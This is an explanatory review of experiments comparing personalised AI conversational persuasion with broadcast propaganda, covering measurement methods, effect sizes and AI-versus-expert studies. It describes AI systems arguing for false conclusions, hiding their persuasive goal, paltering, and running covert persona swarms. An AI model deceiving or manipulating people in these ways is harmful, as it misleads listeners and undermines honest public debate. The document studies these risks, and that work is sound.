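# Personalised AI persuasion compared with broadcast propaganda: experiments on false claims

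## What is being compared and how persuasion is measured

Someone who wants a million people to believe a false story can send them all the same story, or have an AI system argue for it in a separate conversation with each person. Print and radio made the first method possible long ago. The second became practical only with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to write fluent replies. Psychologists, political scientists and AI safety researchers are now testing whether individual conversations change more minds than a single message sent to everyone, and whether they still work when the story is false.

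Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. They also note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. They are worried partly because spreading disinformation through conversation used to require people to do the talking, and a shortage of such people limited its scale. Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, described an earlier version of the concern, in which people enter a conversation without realising that the AI has a goal and come away believing a particular piece of misinformation.

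### Broadcast, and four meanings of "personalised"

Broadcast propaganda here means political or deceptive messaging that sends the same content to a large audience and cannot respond to what people say. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe the broadcast era as one-to-many communication. Social media later let many people speak to many, but influence operations there still relied on human staff, repetition and rigid scripts. Their example is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, though the agency also aimed to spread distrust.

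Experiments usually represent broadcast propaganda with a static message, such as a text, advert or post, that people can't reply to. This is a poor approximation of a real campaign, which repeats its message for months, often through outlets people trust, and reaches their neighbours too.

"Personalised persuasion" is a looser term that writers use for at least four things. The listener, the person whose belief or behaviour someone is trying to change, may be able to reply. The persuader may tailor the message, which means choosing arguments or wording to fit what is already known about the listener, such as age, politics, personality or reasons the listener gave beforehand. The argument may change in response to the listener's answers. The system may also learn from outcome feedback, which is information about how people responded, used to choose later messages or train the system to produce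 them. A given case may have any, all or none of these features.

| Example | Listener can reply | Fits known traits | Changes with answers | Learns from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One television advert for everyone | No | No | No | No |
| Separate adverts for each age group, with the weaker versions dropped after a trial | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot with the same prepared arguments for everyone | Yes | No | Barely | No |
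| Chatbot that knows nothing about the person but answers objections | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chatbot with a profile of the person and training on earlier listeners' changes of mind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested something close to the third row. Its assistant argued against a panel of experts about the budget for a fictional flood barrier, using the same pre-written counterarguments with every participant. For half of the participants, it also explained those arguments through analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. This tailored only the presentation. The taxonomy the paper uses separates this from addressing a person by name and from content matching, which fits the message to whatever drives that person's behaviour. We can therefore learn fairly little about the other kinds of tailoring from an experiment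 on one of them.

Adapting to answers and learning from outcomes are also easy to confuse, since both involve a loop. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) compares the first to a good salesperson, who finds out a customer's reservations by talking and then works on them, which a brochure or video cannot do. This happens within one conversation. Learning from outcomes happens across people, so that what worked on the first thousand listeners shapes what the next thousand hear. It does not require conversation, as advertisers have long tested rival versions of a static advert and kept the winner.

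### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on language models as persuaders, uses "persuasion" to mean any influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. This includes rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that works by producing false beliefs.

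*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes a similar distinction and then separates two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from trying to bypass someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's belief or behaviour changes in a way that damages their interests. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts proposed definitions mainly into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and each kind has difficulty explaining some ordinary cases. Nagging, for instance, seems manipulative although nothing about it is hidden.

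Most measurements in this field do not depend on settling that dispute, because they capture persuasion in the broad sense. If a person rates a belief at 50 before a conversation and 60 after it, the study records a ten-point change whether good evidence or a guilt trip produced it. Researchers must analyse the transcripts separately to find out how much of the persuasion was manipulative.

The traditional definition of deception is also hard to apply to language models. It requires a deceiver to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false, and whether language models have beliefs or intentions is disputed. Jones and Bergen drop the requirement of intent, and reserve "strategic deception" for systems whose misleading output depends on their instructions or rewards. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) says that a system that persuades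 operates as though its claim were true, that a system that deceives does not, and that researchers can test for the difference by changing the system's inputs and watching what it does. The problem matters less in the experiments relevant here, because researchers write the instruction that tells the model which side to argue, so the intention is theirs. In a real campaign, it would belong to whoever ran the campaign.

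Deception does not require a false statement either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies, truthfully, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements is called paltering. Fact-checking Mary's reply would not reveal the deception.

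### False conclusions and false support

Mary's answer shows why "the AI said something false" is too vague. A persuader may argue for a contested opinion, such as that Britain should raise a particular tax, which a fact-checker can't mark as false because people disagree about values and priorities. Or the persuader may argue for a false conclusion, such as that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. In either case, the supporting statements can be true or false. For example, a persuader could use an invented statistic to support a reasonable tax policy, or accurate facts to support a false conspiracy theory.

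Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, rate the accuracy of the theory each participant discussed on a scale from 0 to 100. They separately rate the model's factual claims about it on the same scale, counting anything below 40 as false. The theories need their own rating because some conspiracy theories are true.

If an AI shifts opinions on housing policy while making many inaccurate claims, that is evidence that listeners fail to filter those claims out. It is only indirect evidence that an AI could persuade them of a false conclusion, because the facts contradict such a conclusion and listeners may already know some of them. The direct test is to have the same system argue for true and for false conclusions and compare how much it persuades. If it persuades more when arguing for the truth, the difference is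 the truth advantage.

### How an experiment measures an effect

In a standard design, each participant reads a statement and rates agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns participants to a conversation in which an AI argues for the statement or to a control conversation, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. These participants also spent time typing to a chatbot and rated the statement twice, but the AI did not argue for it.

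The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average agreement after the conversations. If the persuaded group ends at 62 and the control group at 54, the effect is 8 points. If both groups began at 53, the persuaded group rose by nine points, but one of those would have come without persuasion, since the control group also rose by one. An 8-point effect could mean that everyone moved by eight points, or that one person in ten moved by eighty and nobody else moved, so it is not the percentage of people who changed sides.

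Chance alone would produce some difference between two groups, so researchers report a confidence interval around the estimate. Say there are 1,000 people in each group and individual ratings have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 25 points. The standard error of the difference is then

25 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 1.1 points,

and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 5.8 to 10.2. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true effect. With only 100 people per group the interval would run from about 1 to 15, and the same 8-point estimate would tell us little beyond the direction. This is also where the first rating helps. If it predicts the second closely (a correlation of 0.8, say), adjusting for it cuts the unexplained spread from 25 points to 15, and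 the interval for the larger experiment narrows to roughly 6.7 to 9.3.

A follow-up asks the same people again weeks or months later. If the persuaded group is then 2 points above the control group, a quarter of the original 8-point effect remains. Even if every participant returned and the follow-up were as precise as the adjusted estimate above, the remaining effect could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 3.3 points, or between about a tenth and two fifths of the original. Because many people do not return, Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the immediate effect using only the conversations they could follow up, so that the immediate and later effects described the same people.

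Some experiments have no control conversation. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned people to an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory or one that argued against it, and reported each group's change from before to after. They left out a control because earlier experiments of this type had found essentially no change in people who discussed an unrelated topic. This is sensible, but any drift in ratings would still distort the truth advantage. If ratings would have risen by one point anyway, arguing for the theory looks one point stronger than it is and arguing against it looks one point weaker, so the difference between the two effects is off by two points. Small differences between the two directions therefore deserve less confidence than the total distance between the groups, which drift does not affect.

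The comparison group also determines what the estimated effect measures. Akbulut and colleagues compared AI conversations against flip cards, which are static information cards that in this case leaned towards one side. Their results therefore estimate how much more an AI conversation persuades people than a slanted static message does. Using a neutral chat as the control measures the whole effect of the persuasion, which will normally be larger.

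They also report odds ratios, which readers cannot treat as points on a scale. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. One of their outcomes is a "flip", in which a person who started on the opposite side of 50 from the persuader's goal ends on the persuader's side. Suppose a conversation doubles the odds of a flip. The change in the share of people who flip depends on where that share began:

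| Share flipping after static cards | Odds | Odds after doubling | Share flipping after conversation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 2% | 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.222 | 18% | 8 percentage points |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 67% | 17 percentage points |

An odds ratio of 2 can mean that one more person in a hundred flips, or seventeen more, depending on how many would have flipped anyway. The percentage who flip also doesn't measure the change in average agreement, because it counts someone who moves from 49 to 51 but not someone who moves from 10 to 45.

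### The argument that personalised AI is the greater danger

With these terms in place, the case for worrying more about the million conversations than about the single broadcast story runs as follows.

1. A conversation changes a listener's belief more than a static message that argues for the same thing.
2. In conversation, AI systems persuade at least as well as skilled people do.
3. They can do so when the conclusion is false.
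4. Tailoring and outcome feedback make them more persuasive still.
5. The people who deploy them can draw enough listeners into such conversations to shift a population.
6. Existing checks, including listeners' own scepticism, safeguards in the models and later corrections, do not prevent or undo the effect.

Therefore AI that argues for falsehoods with one person at a time is a greater danger than broadcast propaganda.

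Each premise has some reasoning behind it apart from any experiment. For the second, Jones and Bergen note that a model's training data contains far more facts and points of view than any one person could encounter, and that a model doesn't risk its social standing or reputation by defending a weak case. On the third, Costello and colleagues find it plausible that true conclusions have an advantage because more and better evidence supports them, but also that a persuader who is free to invent evidence can always make the most convincing case imaginable. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* supports the fourth by arguing that persuasion is easy to optimise with machine learning because results come quickly and feedback is plentiful. Schroeder and colleagues describe a mechanism for the fifth and part of the sixth, in which one operator runs thousands of AI personas around the clock, and their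 varied language defeats detectors that look for copied text.

The argument depends on some of its premises more than others. Without the fourth, it still holds in a weaker form, provided that plain, untailored conversation is persuasive enough. The second could be somewhat overstated without undermining the argument, because an AI slightly worse than a professional canvasser would still cost far less to run. The third, fifth and sixth premises are each indispensable. If conversation had no advantage over a static message, AI would mainly be a cheaper way to produce ordinary propaganda. The fifth is the easiest to overlook, because the comparison between one story and a million conversations assumes it. A propagandist can pay to show a post to a million people, but a million conversations happen only if a million people choose to start talking and keep going.

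Jones and Bergen also say the argument could fail if AI does not improve on the best messages people already write, or if opposing sides both use it and their effects cancel out.

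## One message for everyone compared with a conversation

### What adverts and canvassers achieve

Concern about AI conversations starts from the premise that a conversation changes a belief more than a static message does. Campaign adverts in the United States provide a baseline for static messages. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran experiments in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Each time, a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched either current campaign adverts or a car insurance advert, then rated the candidates. Across 59 experiments and 34,000 people, an advert moved the rating of its target by an average of 0.049 points in the intended direction on a scale from 1 to 5. This is about 1.2 percent of the scale's range, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.2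 percent. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

A small average effect might hide large effects on some people, so the researchers also compared Democrats with Republicans, attack adverts with positive ones, and closely fought states with the rest. These differences were small too. Some individual weeks produced large estimates, but about as often as you'd expect from samples of that size. If journals had published only the weeks with statistically significant results, readers would have seen four large effects, three of them suggesting that the advert had backfired.

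Field experiments, in which researchers randomise which voters a real campaign contacts, give campaigns even less encouraging results than surveys, where people at least watch the advert. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. The nine new experiments, which added greatly to the evidence on personal contact, also found an average effect of zero. So a conversation with a human campaigner doesn't necessarily persuade a voter.

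There were exceptions. Adverts a few months before an election had an effect, but it wore off by Election Day, as Mother Jones noted in its account of the findings. Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman's own summary.

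All of this work predates modern chatbots, but later estimates for adverts look similar. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised where adverts appeared and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share in the precincts concerned, although the adverts received more than 1.1 million impressions. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, still estimate that political advertising realistically shifts votes by less than one percentage point.

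### What a single exposure leaves out

These numbers probably understate what broadcast propaganda can do, because people in a survey experiment usually see an advert only once. As a rough model of a longer campaign, suppose that each week's exposure adds *e* points and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next week. The total then approaches

*e* / (1 − *r*).

If each exposure has an effect of 1.2 points and half of that effect survives each week, the total levels off at 2.4 points. If nine tenths survives, the total levels off at 12. Evidence that advertising effects fade quickly supports the lower figure, but the model also assumes that the tenth exposure works as well as the first, when later exposures may have a larger or smaller effect. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to content with the same slant could produce increasingly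 large shifts in opinions and voting preferences, in experiments with simulated search results, a simulated Twitter feed and a simulated voice assistant.

The control group, who watched a car insurance advert, had also lived through months of the real campaign by October 2016, so the experiments measured only what one more advert adds to everything people had already seen. Measuring the effect of the whole campaign would require an otherwise identical country without one. The New Republic pointed out that no candidate will stop advertising to help researchers find out whether it works.

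Broadcasting can also affect people in ways that a before-and-after rating of one belief would miss. One is agenda-setting, which means influencing which subjects people think about. A false story about crime may make crime the issue people vote on without changing anyone's opinion of sentencing policy. An experiment can't easily detect this, because the researcher has already chosen the subject by asking about it.

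Apparent consensus is harder still to reproduce in an experiment. When a claim appears on several channels and the neighbours repeat it, people may reasonably take this as evidence that it is widely believed, and perhaps that it is true. Someone who reads a text alone in a survey gets no such evidence, and someone talking privately with a chatbot gets only the chatbot's assurances about what other people think. Both methods can use repetition, since a chatbot that someone uses every day can keep returning to a subject. Comparing one message with one conversation is therefore fair to both methods on repetition, but it leaves out apparent consensus, which mainly helps broadcasting.

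### Static propaganda written by AI

Language models can also write the message that goes to everyone. Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Stanford HAI (2024) summarised in a policy brief, tested this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Americans read articles either from real foreign influence campaigns or written by GPT-3 on the same topics. The researchers used three GPT-3 articles per topic, so that one unusually good or bad text wouldn't decide the result, and discarded any that were much shorter or longer than the human ones. They concluded that foreign actors could use AI to generate persuasive propaganda. GPT-3 is far weaker than any current model, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how early AI became adequate for this job.

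At least one real operation has since adopted such tools. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly.org, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, before and after it began using generative AI. BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers had exposed the site in December 2023. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the analysis covered nearly 23,000 articles, and the site's output doubled while its articles remained as persuasive as before. AI therefore mainly helped this operation produce more propaganda of the traditional kind.

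A later model did better than human writers. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had eight professional political consultants and OpenAI's GPT-4 write messages of under 200 words on three American controversies: vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. The 4,955 participants, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, answered questions about their views either after reading messages that argued one side of each issue or without reading any. In some versions GPT-4 adopted the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican, without naming the party.

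This partisan role-play added little. When GPT-4's adopted party matched the reader's, its messages were 1.2 points more persuasive than GPT-4's ordinary messages when arguing for the statements and 1.3 points less persuasive when arguing against them. Both differences are too small to distinguish from chance. But the ordinary messages were more persuasive than the consultants', by 3.0 points when arguing for the statements and by 2.4 points when arguing against them.

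On all three issues, ordinary GPT-4 was more persuasive than the consultants only when it argued the position of the American right. For example, its messages claiming that US elections are rigged were 4.1 points more persuasive than the consultants' messages, but there was no reliable difference when both argued that elections are not rigged. All eight consultants were Democrats and may have been bad at arguing against their own beliefs, although their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones. They also wrote only 18 messages in total, in a format that consultants may not normally use. It seems safer to conclude that GPT-4 matched these professionals than that it beat professionals in general. Either way, a single AI-written message can be persuasive even when every reader sees the same text, and that is the baseline for judging whether a conversation persuades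 more.

### A conversation against a 200-word message

The best direct comparison comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). It reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, on British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, and produced 76,977 sets of responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once.

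Each participant rated a policy on three questions, such as whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences, and explained their view in writing. One policy was reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Most participants then talked with an AI that tried to increase their support for the policy, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. These included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, presenting facts, and simply being as persuasive as possible. The AI had instructions not to reveal its goal. A control group chatted with an AI about something harmless, such as cats or iPhones. Participants could stop after two turns and still receive full payment, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

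A smaller group instead read a single persuasive message of about 200 words. An AI wrote this too, so any difference between the groups is not due to one having a better author, as it could be if a chatbot were compared with a human-written leaflet. In the first experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the messages and held the conversations. In the third, the larger GPT-4.5 did both. About half of the people in each group received arguments that drew on their stated views or personal details, but this made little difference.

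Reading GPT-4o's message raised support by 6.1 points compared with the control group, and talking with GPT-4o raised it by a further 2.94 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 4.4). For GPT-4.5, the message raised support by 6.9 points and the conversation by a further 3.60 (interval 2.6 to 4.7). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe these advantages as 41 percent and 52 percent. The second figure is right, but 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1, so the relative advantages for the two models are closer than reported. The few dropouts don't explain the result, because the advantages were still 3.09 and 3.44 points when the researchers assumed that none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

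A conversation persuades more than one short message, at least immediately afterwards and among people paid to take part. But the message alone had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. An operator who can reach ten people with a message for every one who will talk to a chatbot would probably have a larger total effect with the message.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also compared different forms of AI persuasion, on immigration and school education, but got a different result. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues say that their finding of a significant advantage for conversation "contrasts sharply" with the results of such smaller studies. Sample size might account for much of the difference. If individual ratings have an unexplained spread of 15 points, an experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent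 chance of detecting a 3-point difference, so a smaller study would often miss a real advantage of this size. The topics differed too, and Americans may have firmer opinions on immigration than British people have on most of the 707 policies.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that conversation may gain more persuasive power from larger models than static messages do, since earlier work on single messages had found diminishing returns. In their study, conversations became about 1.6 points more persuasive for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. But they tested static messages from only two models, and the advantage of conversation was 0.66 points larger for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o, well within the margin of error. Both models are now far behind the best available, so the size of the advantage today is unknown.

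### A month later

In the first experiment, the researchers asked people about the same policies again after a month. Accounts of this follow-up emphasise that conversation has lasting effects, with 36 percent of GPT-4o's initial effect remaining in one set of conversations and 42 percent in another. The supplementary tables give the results for people who had only read a message, which matter just as much for comparing the two methods.

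| What people received from GPT-4o | Effect at once | Effect after a month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.80 points | 3.17 points | 36% |
| 200-word message | 6.05 points | 3.00 points | 50% |

The message lost less of its effect than the conversation did, and after a month the estimated effects were almost the same for people who had read 200 words by GPT-4o and people who had talked to it for nine minutes. Chance is unlikely to explain all of this convergence (p = 0.019). The follow-up is too imprecise to show that the conversation's advantage disappeared entirely, and a remaining difference of one point would fit the data.

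This result is a serious problem for the premise if the danger is lasting false beliefs. It matters less for an operation aimed at the last few days before a vote, when the immediate effect is what counts. The result also comes from one comparison on ten issues. Nobody followed up the GPT-4.5 experiment, where the advantage was slightly larger, so a replication with a current model could produce a different result.

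One possible explanation is that a conversation produces some agreement that depends on the situation. People may be reluctant to contradict a partner who has just spent several minutes answering them, or the arguments may still be fresh in their minds. Or both groups may remember only one or two good points after a month. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

### Is it the interaction or the time?

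People in the conversation group could reply, but they also spent much longer on the subject. Reading 200 words takes about a minute, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The conversation group usually saw more text too, since the AI sent about nine messages per conversation in the GPT-4o comparison. The extra three points might come from the AI answering people's objections, which is the usual explanation, or from giving them more to read.

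The message writer also received a plain instruction to persuade, while the conversations used the eight strategies. This probably explains little of the gap. Across the three experiments, conversations in which the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, more than either static message, even though that average includes several models much weaker than GPT-4o.

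The strategies offer a clue about the effect of interaction, because the researchers assigned them at random. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's views and listens before arguing. It produced the longest exchanges. In the first set of conversations, people whose views the AI didn't know in advance sent it an average of 7.9 messages under deep canvassing, compared with 6.8 when it concentrated on facts and 7.2 under the plain instruction. Yet deep canvassing persuaded less than the plain instruction, and concentrating on facts persuaded most. If back-and-forth were the main cause of persuasion, we would expect the longest exchanges to persuade most. This makes it more plausible that a longer static text with as many facts as the conversations would close much of the gap, though the strategies differ in too many other ways for us to be sure.

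A cleaner test would give the transcript of one person's conversation to someone else to read. Both would see the same arguments at the same length, but the AI would have chosen its replies to suit only the first person. If the reader's belief changed as much as the original participant's, then replying to an individual would have added nothing to the persuasion. A simpler test would compare the conversation with a nine-minute article.

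Why a conversation persuades more than a message may not matter to a propagandist. If people will talk to a chatbot for nine minutes but won't read a political article for that long, then holding their attention is a real advantage of conversation, whatever its replies contribute. But the message persuaded more per minute. Reading it moved people about six points in roughly one minute, while the conversation moved them nine or ten points in nine minutes. Someone with nine minutes of a voter's time might do better with several short messages about different issues, if the voter would read them.

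### Conversations about candidates

People's views of presidential candidates are harder to change than their views on policies such as net zero, and experiments about candidates can be compared more closely with the advertising studies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election.

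In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report that the researchers told the model to be respectful, keep to the facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), unlike the targets of a covert operation. Support for the candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. The model had more effect on people who initially opposed its candidate than on existing supporters, and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. Effects on opposition voters were larger in Canada and Poland, according to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*.

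The team also ran a similar experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effect reached double digits. The method was much the same as in the presidential experiment, so the effect was presumably larger mostly because people had heard much less about the regulation of psychedelics than about Trump and Harris.

This makes it risky to set an AI conversation about one subject against an advert about another:

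| What people received | Subject | Immediate effect, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One campaign advert (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck) | US presidential candidates, 2016 | 1.2 |
| Three rounds of conversation (Lin and colleagues) | US presidential candidates, 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Conversation (Vargiu and Nai, on the Massachusetts experiment) | Legalising psychedelics | 10 or more |
| 200 words by GPT-4o (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | British policies | 6.1 |
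| Conversation with GPT-4o (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | British policies | 8.8 |
| 200 words by GPT-4.5 (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | British policies | 6.9 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | British policies | 10.5 |

The GPT-4o conversation was about seven times as persuasive as the campaign advert, but a short text by the same model, on the same policies, was already five times as persuasive as the advert. Conversation therefore cannot explain 4.9 of the 7.6 points between the advert and the conversation. Those 4.9 points must come from other differences between the studies, such as the subject, the country, the participants, and the use of text instead of video.

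The presidential experiments are a better match for each other, and in them the conversation moved people about twice as far as the advert. This ratio still mixes different candidates, years and rating scales, so the true advantage could be noticeably larger or smaller. Particle.news reports that the AI's effect was about four times that of a typical advert, but that figure is for potential Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. The AI moved a candidate's opponents most, while the figure for a typical advert averages over supporters and opponents, so some of the fourfold difference comes from who was in the comparison.

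## AI compared with skilled human persuaders

Talking with an AI changes people's views somewhat more than reading a short message does, at least at first. But campaigns and charities already employ people to hold such conversations. If these people are as persuasive as an AI, AI mainly makes an old method cheaper, but if they are less persuasive, a propagandist who switches to AI also gets more out of each conversation. To test this, researchers have to decide who counts as a skilled persuader and how to compare them fairly with an AI.

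### Who counts as an expert

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, sorts persuasive ability into rough tiers: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans (such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion), and abilities beyond any human's. An AI may be more persuasive than a random internet user but less persuasive than a good salesperson, or better than most salespeople but worse than Clinton. Whether the professionals are doing their own job also matters, because skill at one kind of persuasion may not carry over to another. The same doubt applies to the political consultants whom Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited.

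Competitive debaters are an attractive comparison for AI because tournaments rank them, but a judge can award someone the debate without changing their own mind about the subject. A former competitor explains in *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating* that debaters defend a side regardless of what they believe, after a short preparation without internet access, and that judges decide who won.

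In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater, an AI system built for debating, argued before an audience that governments should subsidise preschools, against Harish Natarajan, a former world championship finalist. According to Fortune (2019), the system drew its arguments from 400 million articles, and 58 percent of the audience found its content enriching, compared with 20 percent for Natarajan's. Yet having more information to offer did not make the system more persuasive. During the debate, support for subsidies fell from 79 to 62 percent and opposition rose from 13 to 30 percent.

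In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested a later model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. It did better than the humans on clarity and confidence, and about equally well on evidence and originality. A debate opponent can attack a weak argument straight away, but someone talking privately with a chatbot may not know the counterarguments.

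Other studies have compared how well AI and humans change people's minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven of them, which found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether there was a conversation or a single message. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which either an AI or an ordinary person, paid for success, tried to steer quiz takers towards assigned answers, both right and wrong. Quiz takers went along with the AI 7.6 percentage points more often than with a human, although the AI's influence waned as the quiz went on. None of this research established how AI would compare with well-prepared experts in conversation.

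### The human side of the contest

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (first released in June 2026, revised that November), is by far the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The first three covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, raise the state pension age or back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory.

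A chat website randomly assigned each listener to an AI that argued for the policy, a human who argued for it, or a neutral control conversation. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes, and listeners could leave after the second turn. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told them to focus on providing information, because that strategy had worked best in the earlier *Science* experiments on British policies.

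The least skilled group, which the researchers call random laypeople, consisted of 132 people from a representative British sample on Prolific. They earned £12 an hour, plus a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth, and were not told the topics in advance.

To find more talented persuaders, the researchers held a four-round elimination tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations with a separate set of listeners. They invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI, and 87 did so. These winners received £24 an hour and four days' notice. The best four could win prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. For each conversation, everyone also earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, which in practice came to about £8.

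The elite debaters were 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and eleven were continental champions. They voted on which policies they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group argued the same ones. The debaters had three weeks' notice and spent an average of eight hours on research, paid at £30 an hour. They could win the same prizes and bonuses as the tournament winners. Each also held about five practice conversations with real listeners but did not learn how persuasive they had been. For the second experiment, 43 of them came back after eight hours of coaching.

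The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They worked for a British fundraising firm, so policy questions were not their usual subject, although Tadepalli calls them political canvassers. They received £140 an hour, a week's notice and a chance at the same prizes. Unlike the debaters, they had no paid research time and no practice on the platform.

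### The results

The AI was more persuasive than every group:

| Human group | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's lead, in points (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

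These leads are large compared with the differences between the human groups. Successful international debaters had an effect only about one point larger than people who had done well in a three-week tournament on Prolific. Still, the debaters achieved nearly two thirds of the AI's effect (8 points compared with 13). If the AI's effect is alarming, the debaters' effect is probably at least a little worrying too, and human persuaders with that much skill have existed for a long time.

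A 14-minute conversation with a professional canvasser moved people by 6.9 points, the same as reading a 200-word static message by GPT-4.5 in the earlier *Science* experiments. The policies and participants differed, so the match is partly a coincidence. But it suggests that conversation alone is not enough to beat a good static message, and that the AI's advantage over static messages depends on how it uses the conversation.

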